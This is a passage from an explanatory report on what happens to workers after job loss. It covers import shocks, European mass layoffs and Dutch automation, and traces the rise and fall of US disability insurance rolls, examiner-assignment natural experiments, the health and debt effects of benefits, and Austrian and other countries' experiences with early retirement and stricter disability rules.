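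The studies also measure employment differently. Both studies of individuals count a person as employed in any year with any earnings, while the place comparison used surveys that ask whether someone was working in a particular week. A laid-off machinist who finds three months of work a year counts as employed every year in the payroll file, but he would be out of work in about three-quarters of the weeks a survey might ask about. The 2014 researchers think this partly explains why their results look milder than the place results.

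The 2019 recovery figure also excludes the workers most likely to have retired early. *Places versus people* drops each worker at 65, so the figure includes nobody who was over 45 in 2000. A machine operator who was 55 when China joined the World Trade Organization leaves the count in 2011, whether or not she was still working. The finding that factory workers mostly returned to work therefore applies to people who were fairly young when the imports arrived.

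*Too fast to adjust* (2026) uses January 2024 survey data on 1,425 displaced workers. It estimates that 4.0 percent of those aged 20 to 34 left work altogether, as did 6.4 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 18.3 percent of those aged 55 to 67. Some of the oldest group would have retired soon anyway, but an average over all ages is still a poor guide to what happens to a worker in her late fifties.

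### Mass layoffs in seven European countries

The import studies average over everyone who started in an exposed industry or place, including many people who never lost a job. Research on mass layoffs follows only workers who lost their jobs. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan showed in 1993 that these workers suffer large and lasting earnings losses, but later studies used such different methods that researchers could not confidently compare countries. Estimates of the loss in France alone ranged from 16 to 36 percent of earnings.

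In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to payroll registers from seven countries. They selected workers who had been in their job for at least three years, at workplaces of 50 or more people, and who left in a year when the workplace shrank by at least 30 percent. They matched each of them with a similar worker who had not lost a job in this way.

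| Country | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after five years | Fall in employment after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 points |
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 points |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 points |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 points |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 points |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 points |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 points |

Five years after workers lost their jobs, total earnings losses were similar in Austria and Portugal. Austrians who had found work earned about 11 percent less per day than they otherwise would have, compared with about 5 percent less for the Portuguese. Portugal's total loss was as large as Austria's because many more workers there had no job.

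In Italy, Spain and Portugal, people who never returned to work account for 75 to 80 percent of the fall in employment. Women were more likely than men to leave for good. This is much closer to a mass exit than anything in the American records. The figures cover only people aged 50 or under, to limit the influence of early retirement schemes.

For those who found work, much of the pay cut came from moving to an employer that pays everyone less. This explains about a third of the fall in daily wages in Spain, around half in Sweden, Denmark and Italy, and all of it in Portugal. A worker can keep all her skills and still lose pay because the firm that closed paid well. Retraining would not restore that part of her wage unless it helped her get a job at another well-paying firm.

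Denmark and Sweden have generous welfare states and the smallest earnings losses, which counts against the simple idea that generous support keeps people from going back to work. Bertheau and colleagues are cautious about this connection. VATT's *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*, a summary of the research from a Finnish government institute, attributes the smaller losses to policies such as job-search help and training. Seven countries are too few to separate the effects of those policies from other differences between countries such as Sweden and Spain.

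Earnings losses also vary widely within countries. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023), a study of workplace closures in Sweden, found that more than 30 characteristics of workers, employers and local markets each helped predict the size of a worker's loss.

### Dutch firms that automate

A mass layoff is sudden, but an employer that automates may need fewer people each year. *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studies this in the Netherlands, where firms report what they spend on outside automation services. This spending includes self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service, so the study covers much more than factory robots.

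Firms tend to automate in bursts. The researchers looked for years in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, was at least three times its usual level. Of 35,567 firms observed between 2000 and 2016, 10,422 had at least one such year. Firms that automated were already on a different employment path from firms that did not, so the study relies on the timing of each burst.

Over the next five years, people who had worked at the firm for at least three years lost an average of 9 percent of one year's earnings. The loss came from days without work, and those who were working earned about as much per day as before. The American import study found that workers earned less in the years they worked, but some of that loss may also have come from time without work, because a lower wage and three months without a job look the same in Social Security files.

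Unlike the American files, the Dutch registers record unemployment, welfare, disability and retirement benefits. In a draft of the study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) report that benefits replaced only part of the lost pay and that older workers became more likely to retire early. Losses were larger for older workers and in smaller firms. They were also larger among lower-paid workers in the draft, as in the American import study, and among workers with a middling level of education in the published version. Investment in computers caused no such losses.

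The nine percent loss over five years is small compared with the losses in the layoff table, but it is an average over all long-serving staff, most of whom kept their jobs. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, notes that automation is more gradual than mass layoffs and displaces far fewer people. The estimate also covers only workers at firms that automated, so it leaves out anyone who lost a job at a competitor that fell behind.

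### Who is missing from the records

The American payroll file covers 43 of the 48 mainland states. The missing five include Alabama, Arkansas and Mississippi, part of the region where much of the China shock fell. The file also excludes federal employees and the self-employed, so a welder who moves to Alabama or opens his own repair shop looks the same as one who has stopped working. Autor and colleagues checked tax returns and found that most people who disappeared from the file were out of work.

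The Social Security study includes disability and retirement benefits but not unemployment insurance, Trade Adjustment Assistance or food aid. Its 5 percent figure therefore covers only what disability insurance replaced, and the whole safety net replaced more. Like the comparisons of places, both American studies measure only relative effects.

Neither American file records why someone stopped working. A worker who left because of a back problem, one who left to care for a parent and one who gave up looking after a year of rejected applications all appear simply as having no earnings.

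## Disability records: why the rolls grow and shrink

Payroll files stop covering people when their earnings stop, which is about when disability records begin. *Reconciling findings on the employment effect of disability insurance* reports that the share of Americans aged 25 to 64 receiving disability insurance rose from 2.2 percent in 1985 to 4.6 percent by 2008, just before the Great Recession. The disability rolls, the number of people receiving benefits at a given time, peaked near 8.95 million disabled workers in 2014, according to *SSDI in Freefall* (2026), a workers' compensation lawyer's post based on Social Security's actuarial figures. By May 2026 the rolls had fallen 21 percent, to 7.03 million, according to the Social Security Administration's *Monthly Statistical Snapshot, May 2026* (2026). That fall is hard to explain by job loss alone.

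### The clampdown and the 1984 law

The growth started from a level that stricter policy had pushed down. In the late 1970s the agency worried that the rolls were growing and tightened its medical standards, and the share of applicants who won benefits fell from 45 percent in 1976 to 32 percent in 1980. Congress then ordered more frequent reviews of people already on the rolls. Over three years, during what was then the deepest recession since World War II, the agency cut off more than 380,000 people, 40 percent of those it reviewed, and seventeen states refused to comply.

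Congress reversed course in 1984 (Autor and Duggan 2003, *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment*). The new law required examiners to give more weight to pain, to judge mental illness by how well a person could function at work, and to count several minor impairments together. It also barred the agency from ending someone's benefits without substantial evidence that their health had improved. Awards rose by a third between 1982 and 1986, while the economy was improving, so weak hiring is a poor explanation for the increase.

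The law also changed who was on the rolls. A growing share of awards went to people with mental disorders or musculoskeletal disorders such as back pain, who live much longer than people with cancer or heart disease.

| Qualifying condition | Share of awards, 1983 | Share of awards, 1999 | Died within four years of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 16.8% | 10.6% | 81.0% |
| Circulatory disorders | 21.9% | 12.1% | 19.8% |
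| Musculoskeletal disorders | 13.4% | 23.7% | 5.3% |
| Mental disorders | 16.3% | 22.5% | 5.4% |

Longer stays can enlarge the rolls even if the number of people entering each year doesn't rise. Suppose 40 of every 10,000 adults start receiving benefits each year and 10 percent of recipients leave through death, retirement or recovery. The rolls settle at 400 per 10,000, where 40 people also leave each year. If the exit rate drops to 8 percent, they settle at 500. Autor and Duggan did this calculation with the actual award and exit rates and got a long-run level of 5.1 percent of adults aged 25 to 64. The figure in 2001 was 3.7 percent, so they projected another 40 percent of growth over roughly a decade. Nearly two-thirds of that growth had occurred by 2008.

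In 1996, Congress ended disability benefits for people who qualified because of drug or alcohol addiction. About 130,000 people lost their benefits, and an estimated two-thirds of them later qualified again with a different condition.

### Women, age and the benefit formula

Many of the new recipients were women whose mothers had not worked long enough to be insured. Among men, the share on disability insurance rose from 3.1 percent in 1985 to 4.8 percent in 2008. If women were half of the age group, the overall figures imply that the share of women on it rose from about 1.3 to 4.4 percent. If the women's share had grown only in proportion to the men's, the overall share would have risen by about 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.4. By this rough calculation, half of the growth came from women catching up with men.

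Autor and Duggan (2006) concluded that the ageing of the baby boomers played only a small role in the growth of the rolls. The earlier figures for men fit this. In 1979, 113 of every 1,000 men aged 55 to 64 received disability insurance, compared with 108 in 1999. The growth was among younger men. But in 2006 the oldest boomers were 60, and many were still in their forties. Ageing probably did more to raise the numbers in the years just before the peak, because in 1999 men aged 55 to 64 were more than twice as likely to be on the rolls as men aged 40 to 54.

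Benefits also became more valuable relative to low wages, and nobody had planned it. The formula averages a worker's past monthly earnings, after scaling them up for national wage growth, and then pays:

benefit = 90% of the first slice of average earnings + 32% of the next slice + 15% of the rest

The boundaries between the slices rise with the national average wage. If the first boundary were a hypothetical $1,000, a worker earning $1,500 a month would get $900 plus 32 percent of $500, or $1,060, which is 71 percent of her pay. If average wages then rose by 20 percent while hers stayed the same, the boundary would rise to $1,200, and scaling up her past earnings would lift her average to, say, $1,650. Her benefit would become $1,224, or 82 percent of the same pay.

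Disability benefits rose relative to the earnings of low-paid workers across the country. For a man aged 55 to 61 in the lowest-paid tenth, they would have replaced 52 percent of earnings in 1979 and 74 percent in 1999, or 104 percent in 1999 with Medicare included. At the 90th percentile, the cash benefit rose only from 20 to 24 percent of earnings. A weak market for unskilled labour therefore pushed people towards the programme by making jobs scarcer and by making the benefit more attractive compared with the jobs that remained.

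### How disability insurance lowered the unemployment rate

Official unemployment figures count only people who are looking for a job. Someone who loses a job, gives up on finding another and applies for disability benefits is not counted.

Autor and Duggan's argument depends on people they call conditional applicants, who would rather work than claim disability benefits but would rather claim than look for a new job. They would have to give up a wage to apply for benefits they might not get, but after a layoff they no longer have that wage to lose.

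Their model assigns each worker's job a value that depends on pay and health. A period on benefits is worth 1 and a period of unemployment is worth 0. In their illustration, a worker has a 10 percent chance of losing a job in each period and a 50 percent chance of finding a new one when out of work. An application for benefits has a 50 percent chance of success. With these values, anyone whose job is worth less than about 0.82 quits at once to apply. Workers whose jobs are worth between 0.82 and 1.16 are conditional applicants, who apply only if they lose the job. Those above 1.16 look for other work if they lose theirs. If the chance of finding a new job halves to 25 percent, the upper limit rises to about 1.51 and the lower limit doesn't change. A bad labour market therefore adds conditional applicants but doesn't cause more people to quit, and it adds more of them when benefits are generous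 or easy to get.

To test this, Autor and Duggan used the shift-share design to predict each state's job losses from its mix of industries. Among people who had not finished high school, a one-point fall in the employment rate between 1978 and 1984 raised the share who were unemployed by 0.54 points and the share outside the labour force by 0.46. After 1984, almost all of the adjustment came from people leaving the labour force. By the late 1990s, a shock of a given size also led to two or three times as many applications for disability benefits as it had before.

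In the estimate that pools all the years, the share of job losses that ended with the worker leaving the labour force was 0.34 higher after 1984 than before. Between 1984 and 1998, the industries that typically employed high-school dropouts shrank by 8.53 percentage points as a share of all jobs. Multiplying the two figures implies that 2.9 percent of dropouts were out of the labour force but would otherwise have been unemployed. Dropouts were 12.1 percent of adults aged 25 to 64, and 80.3 percent of adults that age were in the labour force, so the unemployment missing from the official rate was 2.9 × 0.121 / 0.803, or 0.44 percentage points. The official rate for this age group in 1998 was 3.4 percent.

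The half-point figure is very uncertain. The standard error on the 0.34 is 0.16, so even if every other number is right, the answer could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.84 points. Dropouts also fell from 26 to 12 percent of the population between 1979 and 1998, and those who remained may have been in worse shape than earlier dropouts. Autor and Duggan adjusted for age but could not fully adjust for this possible change in who dropped out. They tested falling wages, death rates, immigration, imprisonment and unemployment benefits as other explanations, and none changed the result much. They could not separate the effect of the looser rules from the effect of the richer benefits.

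### Coal, oil and the Great Recession

The labour market's effect on disability rolls is easier to isolate where employment depends on a world price. Coal prices soared in the 1970s and collapsed in the 1980s, for reasons unrelated to the health of people in Appalachia. In *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*, Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002) found that a 10 percent fall in local earnings raised disability insurance payments by 3 to 4 percent and payments of SSI, the means-tested benefit, by 4 to 7 percent.

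Charles, Li and Stephens (2018), in *Disability Benefit Take-Up and Local Labor Market Conditions*, repeated the analysis in oil and gas counties, which are more varied and more like the rest of the country. Their estimate for disability insurance was almost the same, at 2.9 percent. Their estimate for SSI was only 1.6 percent, and changes in that programme's rules explain most of the gap.

The coal study may be most useful for its boom years, when mining paid well and participation in disability programmes fell. This suggests that some people with real impairments will work if the job is good enough. The sums are small, however. In a county where disability payments equal 2 percent of earnings, a response of this size would replace less than one cent of each dollar of lost pay.

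Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2021), in *The effect of economic conditions on the disability insurance program*, tracked every application filed between 2006 and 2012 through its appeals, whereas the previous two studies could not follow individual claims. They compared states where the Great Recession hit at different times and with different force. They estimate that the recession led 1.4 million people to apply between 2008 and 2012. About 28 percent of them would have applied anyway a few months later, and the other million would not have applied at all.

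Of that extra million, 42 percent won benefits, compared with 54 percent of all applicants. This added just over 400,000 people to the rolls, or 8.9 percent of everyone who entered in those years. At the peak, roughly eight million more people were unemployed than before the recession, so the programme took in about one new recipient for every 20 of them. Many more than eight million were out of work at some point. The average new recipient was 53 and could expect to draw benefits for 13 years. Maestas and colleagues put the lifetime cost at $97 billion, including Medicare.

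Only 9 percent of the extra applicants had a condition severe enough to qualify automatically. Another 33 percent were awarded benefits because they had a lesser impairment and no skills they could use in another job. So about four in five of those awarded benefits qualified under the rules on age, education and work experience. More than half had to appeal first.

Yagan (2019), a study of tax records, points to a weaker effect. Among Americans who were 30 to 49 in 2007, those in harder-hit places were slightly more likely to be on disability insurance in 2015, but the difference could have been due to chance. The sample leaves out the workers in their fifties whom the rules favour.

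### Britain, the Netherlands and two milder cases

When Britain closed most of its coal mines in the 1980s and early 1990s, recorded unemployment in the coalfields rose far less than the job losses implied. In 1996, Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University published accounts that balanced the coalfields' lost jobs against new jobs, migration, commuting, unemployment and withdrawal from the labour force. Withdrawal was the largest item, and many of the men who withdrew described themselves as permanently sick.

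In later work Beatty and Fothergill compared each district's rate of incapacity claims with the rate in parts of southern England where jobs were plentiful. They allowed for the poorer health of old industrial areas and called the remaining gap "hidden unemployment". For Britain as a whole they estimated this at around a million people in the 2000s, out of more than 2.5 million on incapacity benefits. They argued that most of these people would have had jobs in a stronger local economy, not that they were faking. The estimate depends heavily on the allowance for poor health, since a regional adjustment may miss some of the damage that decades of mining do to lungs and backs.

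The Dutch rolls were even larger relative to the country's size. Around 1990, nearly a million people received disability benefits, when the labour force was about seven million. Disability benefits paid more than unemployment benefits and lasted longer, and employers paid nothing extra when they moved surplus staff onto them, so unions and managers often agreed to do it. The government tightened the medical test and cut benefits in 1993. From 1998 it charged employers more when their own workers went onto the rolls, and from 2002 it required employers and sick workers to try to arrange a return to work before any claim. New awards fell from about 100,000 in 2001 to fewer than 40,000 a year by the end of the decade. Dutch health cannot have improved that fast, but the reforms came so close together that it is hard to attribute the fall to any one of them.

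Disability claims seem less closely tied to the economy in Norway. *Do unions contribute to creative destruction?* tracks workers from 2003 to 2012 and finds that entry to temporary disability benefits followed the business cycle, but much more weakly than entry to unemployment did. Rege and co-authors (2009) earlier found that Norwegian workers were more likely to claim disability benefits when their own plant shrank.

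Canada's rolls were shrinking while American rolls grew. Milligan and Schirle (2017), in *Push and Pull*, studied the two trends by weighing the "push" of weak labour markets against the "pull" of more generous benefits. Haller and Staubli (2026), in *Measuring the Value of Disability Insurance from Take-Up Decisions*, found that local slumps in Canada raised disability claims, as in the American coal and oil studies. They question whether such a surge shows that the benefit is too tempting, as economists often assume. A person who responds much more strongly to an extra dollar of benefits than to a lost dollar of wages probably needs the money more when disabled than when working. In Canada the response to benefits was at least twice as strong as the response to wages. Haller and Staubli estimate that an extra dollar of Canadian benefits costs the government $1.60, counting the people it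 draws out of work, and is worth $2.20 as insurance. Applying their method to American estimates gives a cost of $2.20 and a value of $3.40.

### Why the American rolls fell after 2014

The decline began with the judges who hear appeals. In 2011 the agency started reviewing their decisions more closely and found systematic errors. The share of appeals they granted then fell steadily. Appeals had historically produced about 30 percent of all awards but more than half of those caused by the recession, so the drop in approvals probably hurt displaced workers more than other applicants.

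Baby boomers also began moving from disability to retirement benefits in 2012, when the oldest of them reached full retirement age. The applicants who followed were younger on average, so they were less likely to qualify under the age rules. Maestas and colleagues date the first contraction of the rolls to 2015, after decades of almost unbroken growth.

Employers were also hiring. Bengali, Daly and colleagues compared states over time and found that strong labour markets drew people with disabilities into the workforce more than they drew others. This national pattern resembles the effect of the coal boom, although a strong job market probably does more to prevent new claims than to return recipients to work. Liu and Stapleton (2011) found that only 3.7 percent of recipients leave the rolls for work within ten years.

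Some people who never received disability benefits may have been eligible for them. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, 2019) found that the number of disability recipients fell by 16 percent in areas where Social Security closed a nearby field office. The effect was largest for people with little education and moderately severe conditions, a description that fits many displaced factory workers.

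However, staff cuts cannot have started the national decline, because the rolls were already shrinking while the agency's operations staff grew from 43,221 in 2018 to 46,131 in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The steep cut came later, from 42,250 in 2024 to 37,395 in 2025, and some of those employees may have moved to newly created offices. A growing backlog does not explain the latest figures either. The number of pending first-time claims fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to under 830,000 in 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Social Security Cuts Backlog of Disability Claims by 30%*.

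No study has measured how much each of these causes contributed to the fall, but the fall suggests that mass job loss does not always increase the disability rolls. In spring 2020 unemployment passed 14 percent, yet the rolls shrank that year. Congress had made unemployment benefits unusually generous, most layoffs were short, and Social Security had closed its offices to walk-in visitors. A layoff makes people with health problems more likely to apply, but the size of the rolls also depends on how many applicants the agency accepts and how many recipients reach retirement age.

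The national total can also fall while particular places suffer lasting damage. Hickory, for example, can still have more recipients than it would have had without Chinese imports.

### The plan to stop counting age

The Trump administration's 2025 draft rule would have almost entirely removed age from the decision, narrowing the route that most successful recession applicants used. The losses would have fallen mainly on places that had already lost industrial work. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities names many Southern and Appalachian states, along with Maine, Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where residents are older and less educated than average. An Urban Institute analysis cited by AARP estimated that cutting the number of eligible claimants by 10 percent would save $82 billion over ten years.

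Officials abandoned the plan in November 2025. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told disability advocates at a meeting, and the Social Security commissioner confirmed it days later, ProPublica reported. The administration made no public announcement at the time, and a federal list still showed the rule as due for publication in December. Officials in the first Trump administration had nearly finalised a similar rule, so the idea had already come back once. There was no sign of another revival in 2026.

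Dropping the rule also delayed replacing the agency's catalogue of jobs, a change both parties supported. The Labor Department created the catalogue in 1938 and last updated it in 1991, Nextgov reported. A modern list would drop jobs that have disappeared and add newer desk jobs, so it could help some applicants and hurt others.

The change that did happen, in October 2026, is much narrower. It rewrote the instructions on applicants who cannot do a full range of sedentary work, giving examiners clearer guidelines for judging whether a person's limitations rule out a few sedentary jobs or a large share of them, according to Newsroom America. The ruling behind those instructions remains in force, and age counts as it did before.

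## Natural experiments with disability awards and early pensions

Much of the argument over the abandoned plan to stop counting age was about whether the people it would have excluded could have worked. Comparing applicants who were awarded benefits with those who were denied does not settle this. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013), 15 percent of those awarded benefits had jobs two years after decisions made in 2005, compared with 52 percent of those denied. That gap could overstate the benefit's effect on employment, because the denied applicants were probably healthier on average, or understate it, because they had worked less before they applied.

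### How the examiner design works

An examiner design is a natural experiment that uses the near-random assignment of cases to stricter or more lenient officials. In 2005 and 2006, software in most state disability offices assigned each new claim to the next available examiner. Some examiners approved about 17 percent of claims on first review and others about 64 percent. Maestas and colleagues used records of 2.2 million applications to compare people whose claims went to different examiners in the same office.

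Suppose 10,000 applicants go to strict examiners, who approve 30 percent of claims, and 10,000 similar applicants go to lenient ones, who approve 40 percent. The lenient group starts with 1,000 more awards, but many people in the strict group win on appeal. In the end 6,400 people in the strict group and 6,630 in the lenient group receive benefits. Two years later, 2,800 people in the strict group have jobs, compared with 2,736 in the lenient group. Only the luck of the draw separates the groups, so the 230 extra awards must have caused the 64 missing jobs:

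effect of an award = −64 / 230 = −28 percentage points

The totals are invented, but the two differences match the study's estimates.

The calculation covers only borderline applicants. Someone with advanced cancer gets benefits in both groups and someone with a mild sprain is denied in both, so neither affects the 230 or the 64. Maestas and colleagues estimate that 57 percent of applicants would eventually have won benefits whichever examiner they drew, 20 percent would never have won, and the other 23 percent would have won with the most lenient examiner but not with the strictest. Most examiners are close to average, and sending every claim to an average one would have changed only about 2 percent of results.

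| Age at decision | Would have won with any examiner | Result depended on the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 30% | 32% |
| 30–39 | 42% | 24% |
| 40–49 | 54% | 19% |
| 50–59 | 72% | 19% |
| 60–64 | 62% | 32% |

Most applicants in their fifties, whom the age rules favour, were therefore not borderline cases, so the design cannot show how many of them would have worked without benefits.

The method also assumes that a lenient examiner would approve anyone a strict one would, and that examiners affect applicants' later employment only by granting or refusing benefits. The second assumption is doubtful.

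### How many borderline recipients would have worked

The 28-point effect means that about 28 of every 100 borderline recipients would have had jobs two years later if they had not received benefits. Benefits did not change whether the other 72 worked, and most of them did not. Without benefits, only 19 of the 100 would have earned more than the programme's limit. Maestas and colleagues estimate that borderline recipients would have earned, on average, a quarter to a half of what they earned before applying.

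The effect varied widely with health, from zero for the borderline applicants with the most severe impairments to about 50 points for those with the mildest. It was 37 points for people with mental disorders and 17 points for people with back, joint and similar problems. After four years the average effect had shrunk to 16 points, perhaps because some of the people who lost their claims found jobs but could not keep them.

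French and Song (2012), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, applied the same idea to the judges who hear appeals. A judge who finishes a case receives the oldest one waiting at that office, so applicants cannot choose a lenient judge. Receiving an award lowered the share of people working three years later by 26 percentage points. It had little effect on whether people over 55 worked, which suggests that the 55-year-old machine operator would probably not have found a job if a judge had turned her down.

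People with mental illness also responded little in French and Song's study but strongly in the examiner study. Examiners approve most successful mental health claims at the first stage, so the people who reach a judge may be a different group.

In another natural experiment, Chen and van der Klaauw (2008) compared applicants on either side of 45, 50 and 55, the ages at which the vocational grid becomes more lenient. They estimated that about 20 percent more of the older people who qualified through the grid would have worked if examiners had not initially approved them. Some of those people would still have won on appeal, so the effect of never receiving benefits could be larger.

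Appeals complicate all these estimates. French and Song found that half of the people whom a judge turned down still received benefits within five years. Applicants generally stayed out of work while they kept seeking benefits, because substantial earnings would have disqualified them. Using a model of these choices, French and Song estimate that those denied would have been 35 percentage points more likely to work if they could not have appealed.

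*Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) found that long waits for a disability decision also reduce applicants' later employment. Applicants whom an examiner turns down spend an average of more than 15 extra months on appeals. Those who eventually lose therefore work less than they would have after a quick refusal, so comparing them with people who receive benefits understates how much benefits reduce work. After separating the effect of waiting from the effect of benefits, the paper estimates that receiving benefits reduces work by at least 50 percent more than earlier studies had found. Faster decisions would help applicants who eventually lose as well as those who win.

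The newest estimates are smaller. In *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Targeting and Employment*, Hoynes, Maestas and Strand studied four million appeal decisions from 2007 to 2015. They found that an award lowered the share of people with any earnings by 15 percentage points after four years, close to the examiner study's estimate for the same length of time. An earlier version, *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment* (2023), put the fall in employment at 22 points, so the estimate depends on how the researchers handle the data.

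### What benefits do for health and debt

Reduced work is a drawback of disability insurance, but the money can also keep people alive. Gelber, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives* at the boundary between the first two brackets of the benefit formula. Another $100 of average monthly earnings adds $90 to the benefit just below the boundary, but only $32 just above it. If the money prevents deaths, the relationship between past earnings and death rates should bend at the same point.

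The death rates of 3.6 million new recipients did bend there. The researchers estimate that an extra $1,000 a year lowered the annual death rate of lower-income recipients by 0.18 to 0.35 percentage points, or 18 to 35 fewer deaths a year for every 10,000 people. Each extra year of life cost $36,000 to $65,000, which is near or below the low end of the values economists usually put on a year of life. They found no clear effect among higher-income recipients.

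Extra money prevented the most deaths among people with conditions such as cancer and heart disease, and among those whose claims succeeded at the first decision. Workers who apply after losing a job are more likely to have back pain and to win only on appeal, so extra money may prevent fewer deaths among them.

An award also reduces how much some people work, which may harm some people's health. *The effect of disability insurance receipt on mortality* (Black, French and colleagues, 2024) used the random assignment of judges to measure the combined effect of cash, health insurance and less work. An award raised borderline recipients' chance of dying within ten years by 2.8 percentage points, but it lowered the death rate among sicker recipients, whom most judges would approve.

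These findings are compatible because Gelber and colleagues measured the effect of giving more money to people who already had benefits. In a 2017 draft, Black and colleagues found that awards seemed to reduce deaths among borderline recipients with cancer and increase them among those with back and joint problems. People in the second group need less expensive medical care and are more likely to give up a job they could have done. The researchers conclude that disability insurance probably lowers mortality on average, since most recipients are not borderline. But the evidence gives no assurance that an award would lengthen the life of a displaced worker with a moderate back problem.

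A disability award would probably help a recipient keep her house. Bankruptcies, foreclosures and evictions peak around the time people apply for disability benefits. Deshpande, Gross and Su (2021), in *Disability and Distress*, compared applicants just above and below the ages at which the rules become more lenient. Equitable Growth's *The effects of disability programs on financial outcomes in the United States* explains that the two groups looked alike before they applied, so later differences should come from the older group's higher approval rate. An award reduced the likelihood of bankruptcy by 20 percent, of foreclosure by 33 percent and of selling a home by 15 percent. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that this protection justifies higher benefits and probably a shorter wait for them.

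Financial protection matters especially to people whose problems go beyond a medical condition. A worker with a moderate impairment may also have lost a job, a marriage or her savings, so a benefit that looks poorly targeted on medical grounds may still reach someone in serious trouble. *Beyond Health* (Deshpande and Lockwood, 2022) studies the value of disability insurance against these non-health risks. Hoynes and colleagues cite it among the evidence that the programme's benefits outweigh the harm from discouraging work. This weakens the argument that every award to someone who could have worked is a mistake, although direct help for job loss might provide the same protection without requiring people to stay out of work.

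### Austria's four years of unemployment benefits

In the late 1980s, after mass layoffs in its steel industry, Austria extended unemployment benefits to as much as four years for workers aged 50 and over in selected regions. Younger workers and those living outside these regions did not qualify, so researchers could compare similar people on either side of the age limit and the regional boundaries.

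The benefit was officially for people looking for work, but many used it as a bridge to retirement. Inderbitzin, Staubli and Zweimüller (2013), in *Extended Unemployment Benefits and Early Retirement*, distinguish two effects on other programmes. In "program complementarity", longer unemployment benefits lead to more disability claims later. A man who lost his job at 51 could draw unemployment benefits until 55, when Austria's disability rules became more lenient, and then apply for a disability pension. In "program substitution", workers draw unemployment benefits instead of disability benefits. A man of 56 might do this if the unemployment benefits lasted until he could claim an old-age pension.

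Complementarity was important among workers aged 50 and over, and substitution among those aged 55 and over. The same extension could therefore bring some people onto the disability rolls and keep others off, depending on how close they were to qualifying for the next benefit. Inderbitzin and colleagues conclude that unemployment insurance for older workers was too generous and that the regional scheme was poor policy.

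*Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues, 2020) reports that the scheme led men in eligible regions to retire 5.5 months earlier on average, and women 8.5 months earlier. These averages include people whose retirement age did not change, so some workers must have retired much earlier.

### Early retirement and early death

Kuhn and colleagues also compared death records. For men, retiring a year earlier raised the risk of premature death by 5.5 percent and shortened life by 2.2 months. Since eligible men retired 5.5 months earlier on average, this implies that the scheme shortened their lives by about one month on average. The researchers found no significant effect for women.

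An earlier version by Kuhn and colleagues (2018) put the increase in the risk of early death at 6.8 percent. Retirement Income Journal's *In Austria, earlier retirement was associated with earlier death* gives this as 1.85 percentage points, counting deaths before 73. The extra deaths came mainly from heart disease, heavy drinking and vehicle accidents, which suggests that some men's habits changed after they stopped work. But the government chose these regions because their steelworks were in trouble. If those troubles also harmed men's health in ways the comparison did not capture, the estimate would include some deaths caused by the decline of steel rather than by retirement.

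Other countries do not show a consistent pattern. Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2017), in *The causal effect of retirement on mortality*, studied Dutch civil servants who unexpectedly became eligible to retire early. Among the men, early retirement lowered the chance of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. Hernæs and co-authors (2013), in *Does retirement age impact mortality?*, found no effect in Norway. In the United States, by contrast, men's death rate rises by about 2 percent immediately after they turn 62, when they can first claim Social Security, according to research by Fitzpatrick and Moore that Black and colleagues cite.

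Black and colleagues reviewed this research in a 2017 draft and judged the evidence mixed, with most of it pointing towards harm. The job people leave and what they do afterwards may matter more than the age at which they retire. The effects may therefore differ between a civil servant who accepts a good pension and a steelworker who would have preferred to keep his job.

### When a programme tightens

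If a government makes disability benefits harder to get, some people find work, some claim a different benefit and some end up with neither. The proportions vary widely.

Austria later raised the age at which its lenient disability rules applied. Staubli (2011), in *The impact of stricter criteria for disability insurance on labor force participation*, found that the share of affected men on disability benefits fell by 6 to 7.4 percentage points. The share with jobs rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points, and the share on unemployment benefits rose by 3.5 to 3.9. Roughly half of the men whom the reform kept off disability benefits therefore moved to unemployment benefits, and fewer than half went to work.

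Dutch recipients replaced more of the lost money by working. Borghans, Gielen and Luttmer (2014) found in *Social Support Substitution and the Earnings Rebound* that when the Netherlands reassessed existing recipients under its stricter 1993 rules, each euro of lost disability benefits led to 62 cents of extra earnings and 30 cents from other programmes. These are averages, so earnings gains for some recipients can hide lost income for others.

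*The Labor Market Effects of Disability Benefit Loss* examines a reform in which the Hungarian government reassessed the health and working capacity of a large share of its disability recipients. Of those who left the rolls because of the reform, 57 percent had jobs in the regular labour market, but 38 percent had neither a job nor any benefit. Only about 5 percent were in any other position, so other benefits supported very few of them. The outcome depended heavily on whether someone was already working before the reform.

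American applicants did worse. Hoynes and colleagues found that 26.5 percent of the borderline applicants whom judges turned down between 2007 and 2015 had any earnings four years later, and 11.8 percent earned more than the disability programme's limit. The rejected applicants averaged $5,469 a year, including those who earned nothing. People in the study had averaged about $33,000 several years before applying. Many of the rejected applicants eventually won benefits on another attempt, so those without earnings were not necessarily without income.

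Judges became stricter in those years, and Hoynes and colleagues attribute 28 to 36 percent of the fall in appeal approvals to Social Security's retraining and closer review of judges. They conclude that the stricter standard increasingly excluded people with little ability to work. Their yearly figures are harder to interpret, because borderline applicants who lost their appeals actually earned more towards the end of the period, when the job market was also recovering.

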